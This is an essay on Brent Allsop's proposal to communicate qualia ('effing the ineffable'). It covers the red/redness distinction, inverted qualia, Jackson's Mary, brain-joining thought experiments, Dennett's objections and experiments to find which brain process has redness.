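# Brent Allsop on "effing the ineffable" and empirical tests for qualia

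## Red, redness and the meaning of "effing"

Brent Allsop (born 1959) is an American software engineer who argues that the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the taste of salt, are physical facts about the brain. Many people would call such qualities ineffable, since no description of salt tells someone who has never tasted it what the taste is like. Allsop thinks that once neuroscientists find out which brain process has which quality, people will be able to tell one another what their experiences are like. He calls this "effing the ineffable".

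The Mormon Transhumanist Association's short profile *Brent Allsop* lists Allsop as a co-founder of the association and the founder of Canonizer, a website that surveys opinion on contested questions. The proposal goes back at least to 1999, when Allsop was already using "eff" as a verb on the extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists. In a post that November, *Re: qualia* (1999), Allsop looked forward to the day when someone can say "Oh that's what salt tastes like to you." Allsop then wrote a paper that was published as *Representational Qualia Theory* (2010). A note in the published version gives April 2001 as the date of completion, but Allsop still described the paper as work in progress in a June 2001 post, *Question for Ray Kurzweil*. Allsop restated the theory in a 2015 talk, *Detecting Qualia*, and again, with a cleaner vocabulary, in a journal article, *Physicists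 Don't Understand Color* (2023).

### Qualia and two puzzles about them

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia (singular *quale*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* introduces the term with an example. Someone who looks at a vermilion patch, then a crimson one, then a turquoise one has three experiences that differ in what it is like to have them, and the crimson experience is more like the vermilion one than the turquoise one. Qualia are the properties of experiences that explain these similarities and differences. In 2010, Allsop used the term a little differently, to mean the stuff that conscious knowledge consists of.

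The difficulty of explaining qualia physically is usually called the explanatory gap, a name given by the philosopher Joseph Levine. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre). We understand heat by what it does, such as making mercury expand, and physics explains how moving molecules do this, so the first statement leaves nothing out. The second explains what pain does, for instance how a puncture of the skin leads to avoidance, but not why pain feels the way it does. Colour raises the same problem. A full physical account of seeing a ripe apple does not explain why we have that sort of experience rather than the sort we have when seeing a cucumber, and we can just as easily imagine the two experiences swapped.

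Levine concluded only that we lack an explanation, not that materialism is false. But this implies that even if every quality is identical with some physical state, we may be unable to tell which. Suppose pain goes with C-fibres firing in humans, and we meet aliens with hydraulic nervous systems who behave as if in pain whenever their "D-valves" open. Levine could not see what evidence would decide between "pain is C-fibres firing" and "pain is C-fibres firing or D-valves opening".

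In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, so nobody would ever find out. This is the case of inverted qualia, and Allsop's standard example is a red-green version of it. Locke's version is too simple for ordinary human vision, because the most saturated yellows are lighter than the most saturated blues. A person with the two exchanged would reveal the inversion by judging the strongest "blues" to be lighter than the strongest "yellows". Smaller differences do exist, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1968 experiment by Hurvich and colleagues in which 50 people located pure green, which looks neither bluish nor yellowish, at wavelengths from 490 to 520 nanometres.

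Allsop's proposal is compatible with detectable inversions, and he wants to detect them. But it fails if comparing qualia across persons makes no sense, a view philosophers associate with Frege and Schlick. On that view, "my redness is like your greenness" would be neither true nor false. Allsop's 2010 paper assumes the opposite, that a red quale is the same in any mind in which it occurs.

### From the strawberry to knowledge of the strawberry

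Seeing a strawberry involves a chain of causes. The ripe fruit reflects light of about 650 nanometres onto the retina, which turns it into nerve signals that the optic nerve carries into the brain. After much processing, the person has conscious knowledge of a red strawberry. Each link carries information about the one before without resembling it.

Ordinary colour words do not distinguish between these links, so in 2023 Allsop proposed two words with separate definitions:

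- **Red** is a property of the objects we look at, the initial cause of perception. The word labels anything that reflects or emits "red" light.
- **Redness** is "the intrinsic property of our knowledge of red things", the final result of perception.

Allsop calls a language "qualia blind" if it uses one word for both an object's color and the quale. The 2010 paper was qualia blind by this standard, because it used "green" for the quale and declared that there is no green outside the brain. In the later vocabulary, leaves are green but, as far as anyone knows, lack greenness.

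The main argument that redness belongs to the last link is a thought experiment about swapping signals. In the 2010 version, a computer-controlled splice in the optic nerve exchanges the signals for red and green, so the subject looks at an unchanged green tree and experiences a red one. The 2023 version puts the device immediately behind the retina and uses a strawberry. Red light still falls on the eye as before, but the strawberry now seems green. So the quality cannot be a property of the strawberry or of the light. Allsop gave an everyday example that supports the same conclusion in a February 2000 post, where he noted that pressing on one's eye in a completely dark room can produce a red sensation.

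### Does the swap put redness in the brain?

Allsop wrote in 2010 that the swap "proves" that colours are in our brain, but that conclusion needs a further premise. If the device worked as described, it would follow that the strawberry and the light do not by themselves determine what the experience is like, and that the experience depends on what happens behind the retina. It would not follow that colour is an *intrinsic* property of something in the brain, one that the thing has in itself and not through its relations to other things. A thermometer with crossed wires might read 30 degrees on a 10-degree day. The reading depends on what happens behind the sensor, but nobody would infer that the display is at 30 degrees.

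Many philosophers understand colour experience in roughly this way. They are called representationalists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) defines their view as the claim that sensory qualities are "represented properties of represented objects". When someone sees a real tomato in good light, the redness in the experience is the redness of the tomato. When someone hallucinates a tomato, the experience still represents a red tomato, but no tomato is there. A green after-image likewise represents a green blob in the room that doesn't exist. Nothing inside the head has to be red or green in any of these cases. A representationalist can therefore accept the swap but say that the device makes the brain represent the strawberry, falsely, as green.

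Representationalists locate redness in what an experience represents, whereas Allsop locates it in whatever does the representing, so his "representational qualia theory" is not a version of their view, despite its name. The difference is clearest in the 2010 paper's discussion of a spoon that looks bent in a glass of water. Allsop argues that the spoon is straight but our knowledge of it "most definitely" is bent, and that we know this as surely as we know that we exist. A representationalist would reply that the knowledge represents a bent spoon but need not be bent itself, just as the sentence "the spoon is bent" is not itself bent.

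Another objection to putting greenness in the head is that nothing in there is green. The Stanford entry remarks that anyone with a green physical thing in the brain is probably in big trouble. Allsop has a decent answer. A surgeon who looks at an exposed brain sees it by reflected light and represents it with the surgeon's own qualia, so its grey look is evidence about the light it reflects but little evidence about which qualities it has. This removes the objection but gives no positive reason to think that greenness is there.

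A better argument for Allsop starts with an imagined woman whose colour signals have been crossed since birth. She has learned to call strawberries "red" and picks the ripe ones as well as anyone. It is awkward to insist that she misperceives every strawberry while everyone else sees them correctly. But if she and her neighbours all perceive the colour correctly, their experiences represent the same colour and still differ in quality, so the quality is not the represented colour. Some representationalists accept that she is in error, and Sydney Shoemaker proposed that experiences also represent further "appearance properties", which differ between her and her neighbours. If these replies fail, simple representationalism is in trouble, but Allsop's conclusion still does not follow. Her brain may also be organised differently from theirs, and functionalists could attribute the difference in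 quality to that, since they hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of.

### Why a word needs a dictionary

A figure in the 2023 article illustrates much of the theory. It shows two people and a robot, all of which have the information that something is red. The first person represents it with redness, the second with greenness, and the robot with the word "red". On Allsop's view, there is something it is like to be in either of the first two states, and the robot's word means nothing without a dictionary.

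The robot's word is an abstract representation, a state that carries information only under an interpretation, whatever it is made of. A binary number stays the same when it is copied from a magnetic disk to a memory chip, although the medium is different. Engineers build computers so that the medium will not matter. Allsop's favourite example is the colour-matching machine in a paint store. As Allsop (1999) pointed out on the extropians list, such a machine detects and remembers colours better than any person, but any set of distinguishable states would serve it equally well. Allsop therefore separates the question of how intelligently a system handles colour from the question of what its representations are like.

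Allsop uses "dictionary" to mean whatever links a symbol or description to the thing it stands for. The letters "Au" are useless to a person who cannot connect them with gold. The same is true of "red" and, less obviously, of a complete scientific description of the brain process that has redness, because the description is itself made of symbols. Definitions must eventually end in an example that a person experiences and can point to. According to Allsop, physicists and neuroscientists lack the dictionary entry that identifies which of their descriptions of stuff in the brain is a description of redness. (He uses the neurotransmitter glutamate as a placeholder.) With that entry, the two people in the figure could truthfully say, "My redness is like your greenness, both of which we call red."

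Representationalists also deny that representing red is enough for something to look red, since a person can represent red by saying the word or waving semaphore flags. They require the representation to be of a specifically visual kind, and some define that kind by the role it plays in the system. Allsop instead requires an intrinsic quality. The figure assumes his answer without arguing for it. A functionalist would want to know what else the robot does with its stored word before agreeing that there is nothing it is like to be the robot.

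Allsop also claims that much of Levine's explanatory gap comes from the ineffability of qualia, so better terms and a dictionary would do much to close it. This seems to merge two questions. A dictionary would identify *which* process has redness, but Levine asked *why* that process should have that quality rather than another, and a dictionary entry would not explain that. The D-valve problem also applies here, since two dictionaries could agree about every human brain and disagree about everything else.

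### What Mary lacked

The philosopher Frank Jackson invented Mary, the best-known character in this debate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes her as a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From lectures on a black-and-white television, she learns every physical fact, including all the causal and relational facts and all the functional roles. When she leaves, she sees colour for the first time. Jackson argued that if she learns something at that moment, then the physical facts were not all the facts, and physicalism is false.

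Allsop accepts that Mary learns something but rejects the conclusion. On the 2010 reading, Mary knew everything about the causes and effects of colour. She may even have had a table showing that one pattern of neural activity goes with "colour A" and another with "colour B", but she lacked the dictionary that links "A" to the quality itself. In the 2015 retelling, she can examine her own brain with her instruments and discover that she has never experienced redness, but this still does not tell her what redness is like. On this account, the quality she finally experiences is a physical property of brain matter that descriptions of cause and effect leave out. Allsop insists that it nevertheless has effects, and says that the difference between redness and greenness is why we reach for the strawberry and not the leaves.

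This rescues physicalism by widening what counts as physical, but the move may be unnecessary if Jackson's later view is right. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson took seriously the possibility that science reveals mostly the causal and relational nature of the world and that we know little of its intrinsic nature, which is close to Allsop's starting point. But Jackson hoped and believed that this was not actually the case, and he no longer thought his original argument gave any reason to hold that Mary learns something new about how things are. Mary can still illustrate Allsop's distinction between causal and qualitative knowledge, but someone who doubts the distinction can also doubt that she learns a new fact from her new experience.

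Mary fills the gap in her dictionary by leaving the room. Effing would fill such gaps deliberately. The glossary of the 2010 paper defines "eff" as "To communicate that which is ineffable", gives the taste of salt as its example, and requires that the very same quale occur in the other person's consciousness. A sentence about redness and greenness could not meet that requirement alone, but Allsop later broadened the term to include three forms of effing. The weak form uses a dictionary to compare qualities in words, the stronger form gives a person a quality they have never experienced, and the strongest form joins two brains so that each person experiences the other's qualities directly.

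## Three ways to communicate a quality of experience

Allsop set out the three forms of effing in 2023 and said that only the weak form has to assume that the same stuff, behaving in the same way, has the same quality in everyone's mind. This assumption is harder to avoid than he suggested.

### Comparing qualities in words

Suppose neuroscientists have found out which brain process has redness and which has greenness. Allsop uses glutamate and glycine as placeholders for these processes. Two people look at the same strawberry, and the neuroscientists detect glutamate in the first person's knowledge of it and glycine in the second's. The first person can now truthfully say that her redness is like the other person's greenness. She learns that strawberries look to the other person roughly as leaves look to her. She doesn't experience a new quality, because she already knows greenness from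 looking at leaves. The statement would mean much less to someone who has never seen colours.

In the 2015 talk, Allsop explained that such a comparison needs two translations. To notice an inversion, an observer must know which qualities go with the processes in the other brain and which go with those in their own. He said that an observer who knew both could detect inverted qualia in a "provable way". The 2023 article is more cautious. I can learn what your experience is like by finding glycine in your brain only if glycine has the same quality in your brain as in mine, and Allsop now admits that this is an assumption.

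This assumption is reasonable for someone who thinks that qualities are physical properties, since we expect gold to melt at the same temperature everywhere. But no two brains are alike in every respect, so someone has to decide which respects count. Jason Resch, who favours a functionalist account of the mind, raised this problem in an email discussion that Allsop started in July 2025, *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better*. Resch wrote that even if the scans of 1,000 people match, we must still decide whether a match in chemistry, neural activity or function is the one that matters, and that any such decision assumes a philosophy of mind. If two people have the same glutamate in differently organised circuits, a dictionary based on chemistry will list their qualities as the same, while one based on organisation may list them as different. Asking the two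 people won't settle the question, because both call the strawberry red.

Giovanni Santostasi, a member of the extropy-chat list who has done research on sleep and memory, had a different complaint. Santostasi (2023) wrote in *Why stop at glutamate?* that science makes maps, and that Allsop was like a man who touches the blue line on a map and objects that his finger isn't wet. A good model of redness describes what happens in the brain when people see red. The model isn't defective because reading it doesn't make us see red.

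Allsop answered that redness is the map and the territory is the strawberry and its light, so he saw no reason why we shouldn't find out what the map is like. He also asked whether someone could model Santostasi's redness and greenness, observe another brain seeing red, and find that it matched the model of greenness. Santostasi came close to saying yes. He imagined recording the brain activity of 1,000 people as they looked at red and green screens, then meeting a subject whose response to red clearly fell among other people's responses to green. He wrote that a rare condition might have changed that person's wiring so that it translated red into a green pattern.

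So the map objection barely affects the weak form, since a dictionary is a kind of map. The two sides still disagree about whether conveying an experience is part of science or only an application of it. Santostasi even said that a good model would let him produce an experience of red with electrodes in the brain of someone whose optic nerve was severed, which is very nearly the stronger form.

### Giving someone a new quality

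The example in the 2010 paper is a person born unable to taste salt because some of the machinery that produces the taste is missing or defective. Doctors modify that part of the brain to resemble the same part in other people, then stimulate it without using any salt, and the patient finds out what salt tastes like. Allsop thought medicine was already moving in this direction, since surgeons could make a patient see a spot of light in a dark room by stimulating the visual cortex.

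By 2015 Allsop was using a colour as his example. Most people have three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells behind colour vision, but tetrachromats have four, and Allsop supposed that they represent what they see with a fourth primary colour. To show this colour to someone else, engineers would have to extend that person's systems for detecting colour and being aware of it, install whatever is responsible for the fourth colour, and throw a switch. In 2023 he replaced the tetrachromat's colour with "grue", his name for a quality that someone finds in nature but nobody has ever experienced.

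The replacement changes what the person learns. Someone who receives grue finds out what a certain physical process is like and can add it to the dictionary. This requires no assumption about other minds, but it also doesn't communicate anyone else's experience. The salt patient learns about other people's experience if the repaired tissue has the same quality in the patient as the original tissue has in them. The tetrachromat's colour requires the same assumption. The stronger form therefore avoids the weak form's assumption only when it doesn't convey another person's experience.

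Resch doubted that the visual cortex of a colour-blind person has the right circuitry for the colours of someone with normal vision. He cited monkeys given gene therapy for colour blindness, whose neurons, he said, took several weeks to rewire before the animals could tell the new colours apart. *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment, which used a virus to carry the human gene for a red-detecting pigment into the eyes of squirrel monkeys. Two males, Dalton and Sam, learned to use their heads to touch coloured patches of dots on a grey background for a reward of grape juice, according to BioEd Online. Ophthalmology Times reports that the test covered 16 hues and that the monkeys repeatedly failed the same red-green discrimination before treatment. The researchers first detected the gene at work about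 9 weeks after the injection and found it more active at 20 weeks. The monkeys' new ability lasted for more than a year.

These dates weaken Resch's reading, because the gene itself took weeks to become active and the delay may not have been the time neurons needed to rewire. National Geographic's *Gene therapy gives full colour vision to colour-blind monkeys* reports that Katherine Mancuso doubted that much rewiring was necessary, although a summary from the US Department of Health and Human Services (2009) described the result as a demonstration of plasticity in the adult visual system. According to a later review, *Plasticity in perception*, it is still uncertain how far the monkeys' brains used existing pathways and how far they recalibrated. Nobody knows how the extra receptor affected the way colours looked to the monkeys, or which quality, if any, came with their new ability to tell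 colours apart, and this gap matters more for effing.

Allsop replied to Resch that a person who lacks the circuitry can be given it, as in the stronger form. Resch answered that this would turn a dichromat (someone with two types of working cone) into a trichromat, so no dichromat would ever learn what a trichromat's red is like. Similarly, a beetle could experience a human's feeling for Bach only if somebody rewired its brain to be effectively human.

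The beetle is a good example, since very little of the beetle would be left to learn anything. The dichromat is a worse example, because she would presumably remain the same person, remember her earlier life and be able to say what had changed, which is all Allsop needs. Resch also argued more generally that a mind in one conscious state cannot know any other conscious state, but this would also prevent me from knowing what my headache was like yesterday.

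The nearest thing to grue so far is a colour called "olo". Ordinary light cannot stimulate the M cones, which respond most to middle wavelengths, without also stimulating the neighbouring L or S cones. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, got around this by aiming a laser at individual cones. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each of five subjects, tracked eye movements, and delivered 100,000 tiny doses of light a second. The colour appeared in a square 0.9 degrees wide, slightly to the side of where the subject was looking.

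The subjects made 222 colour matches, some to olo and others to different colours. Every subject who tried to match olo with the purest natural blue-greens had to dilute olo with white light, which means olo lay outside the natural range. Subjects called it "teal" or "green, a little blue", and rated its saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for natural colours of matching hue. When the researchers deliberately misdirected the light by two cones, the colour shifted back towards the laser's ordinary colour. They estimated that even with correct aim, two-thirds of the light absorbed by cones went to the target's neighbours, so olo falls well short of pure M-cone stimulation.

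Reading that olo is an extremely saturated blue-green does not show anyone what it looks like, which illustrates Allsop's point. But the laser changed the signal that left the retina, not the machinery of the brain, and the researchers did not look for a brain process that has the quality of olo. The matches also do not compare one person's olo with another's. Five people who experienced different qualities could have made the same matches, as long as the relations between their colours were the same. Fong and colleagues suggest an experiment closer to Allsop's interests, using the laser to try to elicit full trichromatic vision in a red-green colour-blind person, who could describe the result, unlike Dalton and Sam.

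### Joining two brains

Allsop's strongest form of communication needs no dictionary. In the 2015 talk, he imagined a person whose left hemisphere has knowledge of a red strawberry and whose right hemisphere has knowledge of a green leaf. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, somehow lets the person be aware of both colours at once and notice how they differ. Allsop proposed a connection that would do the same between two brains. In 2023 he called it a neural ponytail, after the film *Avatar*, and described two people using one while they hug. Each is aware of the scene in front of them and, through the partner's eyes, the scene behind them. If the partner's qualia are inverted, red and green are swapped in the scene behind compared with the scene in front.

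To build this, engineers would have to know how a brain binds separate qualities into one experience, which nobody knows yet. The two people could then compare their experiences almost directly, and Allsop would use such comparisons to check the assumption behind the weak form. If Stathis Papaioannou, another participant in the 2025 discussion, had redness in a different physical material, Allsop would bind that material into his own experience and see whether it was the same redness. Papaioannou replied that this works only if the two materials are compatible. Beings made of plasma inside stars might have redness too, and we would have no way to find out. This is much like Levine's problem with the aliens and their D-valves, and the ponytail solves it only for creatures that engineers can join together.

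In his best-known example from this exchange, Resch supposes that a person who loves the taste of chocolate is joined to a person who hates it, and they eat some. He expected the merged mind to have one of the two original experiences or a third that neither person had had before. Either way, at least one of them fails to learn what chocolate was like for the other.

Allsop replied that chocolate is a needlessly complicated example. He distinguishes elemental qualities, such as redness, from composite ones, which bind elemental qualities with memories, expectations and feelings. One person may dislike redness because of a bad experience, and another may like it because of good ones. Allsop thought it would be doable, though not exactly simple, for the joined mind to be aware at once of redness bound with the bad associations and redness bound with the good ones.

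Resch was not persuaded that even red is elemental, because we experience it at some position in a visual field and it may change when a new dimension of colour is added around it. This seems to me the right objection to pursue. Allsop's answer works if an element keeps its quality when combined with new elements, so that the redness in the joined experience is the same redness as before. This resembles the weak form's assumption that the same process has the same quality in two brains, but the strongest form needs the process to keep its quality when those brains are connected.

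Some craniopagus twins, who are joined at the head, already live with joined brains. *Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of the pairs had fused brain tissue. The best-known pair is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains connect at the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) reports that each twin can describe what the other's eyes receive and can locate a touch on the other's body. When Tatiana eats certain foods, Krista reacts with aversion.

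This last detail suggests an answer to the chocolate question that Resch did not list, in which two people share a taste but each keep their own likes and dislikes. But the shared thalamus may just pass signals from Tatiana's tongue to Krista's cortex, which then produces Krista's own taste in the usual way. A ponytail would have to join finished experiences, and as Zohny and Savulescu note, empirical methods cannot show directly whether the twins share any. The twins have also been connected all their lives, so neither can say how her experience changed when the connection was made.

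Artificial links are much further off. The same article describes the 2019 BrainNet experiment, in which two people watched a game like Tetris and sent their decisions about rotating a block to a third person, who could not see the screen. The third person received the decisions through magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex. In Allsop's terms, these decisions were abstract representations, and the receiver needed to know the code.

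### Dennett's cable and the claim of infallibility

Allsop claimed in 2023 that awareness of bound qualities in another brain "cannot be mistaken", which he had not said of joined brains in the 2015 talk. He defended the same certainty about one's own qualities in 2010, with the bent spoon, and in 2025, with a bent pencil. The 2023 claim extends that certainty to a partner's qualities.

Decades earlier, Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, had used a brain link to argue for nearly the opposite, that such a device could not settle whether two people's qualia differ. (In Dennett's satirical dictionary, "to quine" means to deny resolutely the existence of something real.) In his thought experiment, a device feeds your visual experience into my brain, and I report with my eyes closed that the sky is yellow and the grass is red, which seems to show that our qualia differ. But when a technician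 turns the plug upside down and reconnects it, I report a blue sky and green grass. Dennett argues that the builders could only calibrate the device by making our reports agree, and those reports had already failed to settle the question.

Allsop can partly answer this. The wiring of the plug matters in Dennett's machine because the machine sends a signal that my brain turns into an experience of my own. The ponytail is supposed to leave your redness in your brain and make it part of a larger experience, so there would be no copy to get wrong. However, the joined mind must also notice the two colours, compare them and report the result, all through connections that somebody installed. If different wiring would lead the same pair of brains to report "different" instead of "same", Dennett's question about the wiring applies to the ponytail too.

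Hirstein (2008) made a similar proposal in *Mindmelding*. He imagined connecting one person's temporal lobes, where he locates much of conscious perception, to another person's prefrontal lobes, which monitor and use it. The second person might then exclaim that what the first calls "red" is green. Hirstein would choose the wiring without consulting reports, by matching each fibre to its nearest anatomical counterpart in the other brain. Trusting this rule requires already assuming that matching anatomy preserves quality. Hirstein also expects that the brains may need a "tuning period" to work together. If they adjust until both people agree about the colour of grass, they may erase the inversion that the experiment was meant to reveal.

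Dennett's neurosurgery cases raise the same problem within one person. You wake up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. A surgeon may have crossed the signals in your optic nerve, which by hypothesis inverts your qualia, or left those pathways alone and inverted the links you use to compare today's colours with remembered ones. You would be equally astonished in both cases, and you could not tell from your experience which had happened.

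Binding helps to some extent, because two colours that are present together don't have to be compared through long-term memory. A joined pair could notice a difference between them as easily as anyone notices that a strawberry differs from its leaves. But the pair could not establish in this way that either colour is the one its owner saw before the connection. Resch made the same point when he asked which mind would be processing the memories. A merged mind would use its new, merged equipment to recall how tomatoes used to look.

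This limits how much infallibility helps Allsop. Dennett compares the person who insists "I know how it is with me right now" to Wittgenstein's man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head. The claim is safe because it has almost no content. The joined mind perhaps cannot be wrong that it has this quality here and that quality there, but Allsop wants it to be able to say "so *that* is what your redness is like". That claim is about another person's experience before and after the hug, and nothing about the hug guarantees that it is true.

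Andrés Gómez-Emilsson described a related difficulty in *A workable solution to the problem of other minds* (Qualia Computing, 2015). He wanted to establish whether another being is conscious at all, and he too considered a bridge modelled on the corpus callosum. Like Allsop, he thought that a merged pair could look at one object through both sets of eyes and compare the qualities. But he took seriously the possibility that the other brain might only be extra hardware for yours. You could then wrongly conclude that it had been conscious all along, when it was a zombie (a being with no experience) before and after the merger.

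His remedy is a puzzle that he thinks you can solve only by comparing qualia, such as arranging colours in a space so that the distances match how different they look. You merge with the other being, point out in the shared experience what the puzzle's words refer to, and separate. You then distract yourself while the other being, cut off from outside information, works on the puzzle. When you merge again, you look for a memory of how it reached the solution. If you find one, and you had no time to solve the puzzle yourself, the other being must have solved it while you were separated.

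This improves on a bare merger because it tests what the other brain can do alone. But it assumes that no unconscious system could solve the puzzle, and it seems a machine could work out colour distances from data on which colours people confuse. It also relies on a memory that the merged mind reads back afterwards, and Dennett's second surgeon can forge that kind of evidence. If the other being passes, you learn that it handles qualities in the same pattern as you do, but an inverted being could pass too. To find out whether its yellow is like yours, you would still have to rely on the comparison the two of you made while joined.

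## Experiments to find which brain process is redness

The weak form of effing needs a dictionary that identifies which brain process is redness, and Allsop would compile it by trial and error. Investigators would propose a process, then look for a person who experiences redness without it, or a person in whom it occurs without redness. If they found either, they would reject the process and try another. In the 2015 talk, Allsop described the target as a "necessary and sufficient" set of detectable properties, which might turn out to be material, functional or something else.

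Allsop's usual example of a proposal is that redness is glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. In 2023 he called this probably "overly simplistic", if only because there are so many shades of red, and said he uses it because it is simple and easy to falsify.

The hypothesis is false if read literally, because neurons release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, throughout the brain even when someone is listening to the radio in the dark and experiencing no redness. Allsop's more careful 2023 version predicts redness whenever glutamate is "computationally bound" into a conscious mind, and perhaps the radio listener's glutamate isn't bound that way. But nobody can yet tell bound glutamate from unbound, so a defender can explain away any case of glutamate without redness by saying the glutamate was unbound. For now, only a case of redness without glutamate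 could refute the hypothesis.

To show how the search might succeed, Allsop's talk describes an imaginary world with three colour qualities and three neurotransmitters. In this world, glutamate has redness, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. If a chemist there takes the glutamate out of a brain and piles it on a table, the pile reflects white light. Her brain therefore represents it with aspartate, so it looks white even though it has redness. Glycine reflects green light, so it looks the way it really is, but only by coincidence. Like the surgeon with the exposed brain, the chemist can't learn a substance's quality by looking at it. She has to find out what it is like to have that substance at work in her own visual experience.

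### Which level to search

Resch asked why anyone should pick molecules as the candidate for redness. In the April 2023 thread *Why stop at glutamate?*, he listed 18 physical levels of organisation in the brain, from the whole brain down through neurons and proteins to quantum fields. If a molecule is just a pattern of activity in quantum fields, he saw no reason why a larger pattern, such as the processing in the visual cortex, couldn't also be a candidate.

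Allsop replied that "any and all possible levels are viable", but in the same message he ruled out the highest ones. We see thousands of points of colour, and one point can change from redness to greenness while the others stay the same. He concluded that redness must belong to something smaller than a brain module. He suggested molecules or proteins, and doubted that the answer would require new physics.

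This argument rules out less than Allsop thought. It shows that a module can't simply switch as a whole between a redness state and a greenness state. But a network of neurons can hold thousands of colours in one overall pattern of activity, and a change at one point then alters the pattern slightly. The argument therefore doesn't rule out Resch's larger patterns.

When a person looks from a strawberry to a leaf, the brain's chemistry and its pattern of activity may both change, and a scan can't show which change matters for the quality of the color experience. To find out, an experimenter would have to alter one and hold the other fixed, for instance by replacing glutamate with a different molecule that does the same job.

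### How a decoder can hide an inversion

Suppose scientists in the three-colour world have a scanner that distinguishes glutamate from glycine. Person A represents red things with glutamate and green things with glycine, and person B does the reverse. For each person, the scientists build a decoder, a program that uses the scan to identify the colour of the object that person is looking at. They train each decoder on scans labelled with the object's colour.

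| Person and object | Chemical in the scan | Label from the person's own decoder | Reading from one physical map for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees a strawberry | Glutamate | Red | Redness |
| A sees a leaf | Glycine | Green | Greenness |
| B sees a strawberry | Glycine | Red | Greenness |
| B sees a leaf | Glutamate | Green | Redness |

Both decoders are always right, so someone who reads only their labels won't suspect that A and B differ. A single map that always translates glutamate as redness and glycine as greenness reveals the inversion.

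Allsop thinks real decoding studies are like the separate decoders, and he calls them qualia blind. His main example is the work of the neuroscientist Jack Gallant, whose group reconstructed films that people were watching by using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Allsop asked Gallant how the reconstructions got their colours. According to Allsop, Gallant first said that they had "just false-colored it", and Allsop took this to mean that the colours came from the original film. In 2023 he made the same criticism of later studies, arguing that they map brain responses back to the stimulus and use a different map for each subject.

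Allsop is right about what such decoders can show, but his criticism of the researchers is weaker. They wanted to know what people were looking at, and the stimulus is the correct source of labels for that purpose. The inversion also remains in their data, because A's decoder and B's decoder contain opposite rules that anyone could compare. In real brains, though, it is difficult to tell such a difference from ordinary variation in anatomy.

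Allsop compares this task to deciphering the Rosetta Stone. Researchers would look for physical patterns that recur across many brains, including those of people with various kinds of colour blindness. For example, scans of people looking at shiny red and shiny green things might share a pattern for the shine but differ for the colour. Researchers would need a consistent map before they could find out how much people's qualities vary.

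### Calibrating a quale reader

An instrument that applied such a map correctly would be a quale reader, able to detect reliably which quality a person is experiencing. Calibrating it is the hard part, because we know other people's redness only through what they say and do.

Suppose the glutamate hypothesis is true, and investigators test it on A and B. B looks at a strawberry, says "red", and has no glutamate in the relevant place. If the investigators take "red" as a report of redness, they will conclude that redness can occur without glutamate and reject the true hypothesis. They would avoid this mistake only if they already knew that B was inverted, which is what they built the instrument to discover.

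So the search has to begin within one person, and the investigator is the obvious choice, since Allsop's comparison already requires her to know which of her own brain processes has which quality. She would scan her brain while looking at strawberries and leaves, then scan it again while wearing glasses that swap red and green. She could also press on her eye in the dark until she saw red. A process that was present exactly when she experienced redness in all these tests, whatever light reached her eye, would be a serious candidate. She could then look for it in someone else's brain, assuming, as the weak form does, that the same process has the same quality in both brains.

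Although this procedure separates redness from red light, it does not separate it from the investigator's judgement that she is experiencing redness. Any process that reliably led her to that judgement would pass the same tests. She also has to remember the redness from one scan to the next, and Dennett's "Quining Qualia" gives reasons to distrust such memories. Stimulating or blocking a candidate process would show whether it makes a difference, but she would still learn the result by making the same kind of judgement.

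In *Quantum consciousness, quantum mysticism, and transhumanist engineering*, Ben Zaiboc (2017), another contributor to extropy-chat, attacked the proposal earlier in the chain. He wrote that the glutamate example contradicts what we know about neuroscience and is "not a simplification, it's a fabrication". He would have accepted a candidate such as a specific pattern of nerve impulses in certain tracts. He also doubted that one signal would cover every experience of red. Seeing a red ball during a game of tennis might produce a different signal from remembering a red ball in a photograph of the same game.

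Zaiboc's objection to glutamate is correct but minor, since Allsop would happily replace it with a pattern of impulses. The objection about calibration is more serious. Suppose researchers find the signal that goes with red in Bob, then detect it in Susan, who insists that she is seeing pink. Zaiboc thought they would have to recalibrate the scanner for every individual. If he is right, the quale reader is just a set of separate decoders, each fitted to one person's reports, and it can miss an inversion. Allsop would want to say that Susan's experience may be like Bob's although she uses another word. Zaiboc would say that the scanner needs adjusting, and the example gives no reason to prefer either explanation. But Zaiboc did treat whether a common signal exists as an empirical question, and he told Allsop to do the experiment.

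Resch objected that deciding which kind of match counts already presupposes a theory of mind, and even finding a common signal would not answer this objection. In July 2025 he agreed that if we could answer "What is redness?", we would automatically know which theory is correct, but he couldn't see how this shortcut could work in practice. A type-physicalist (who identifies kinds of experience with kinds of brain state) and a functionalist would look for different things. Allsop answered that all such issues "can be resolved in objectively observable ways", and suspected that Resch thought something about consciousness is not objectively knowable.

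Allsop can fairly say that investigators can test candidates from every theory in turn. A theory of mind can guide the search without deciding its result. But Resch's objection still holds if a chemical and a function both pass the tests in the investigator's own brain, because she can't tell from those tests which one to look for in someone else's.

### One map for many brains

The test that Santostasi imagined, with 1,000 people and two coloured screens, comes close to what Allsop asks for. Researchers would record brain activity with fMRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or preferably both. In the simplest analysis, they would plot each response as a point, with activity in a region associated with red on one axis and in a region associated with green on the other. Santostasi expected two clusters with some overlap. Researchers could then compare a new person's response with these clusters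 to calculate the probability that the person was seeing red.

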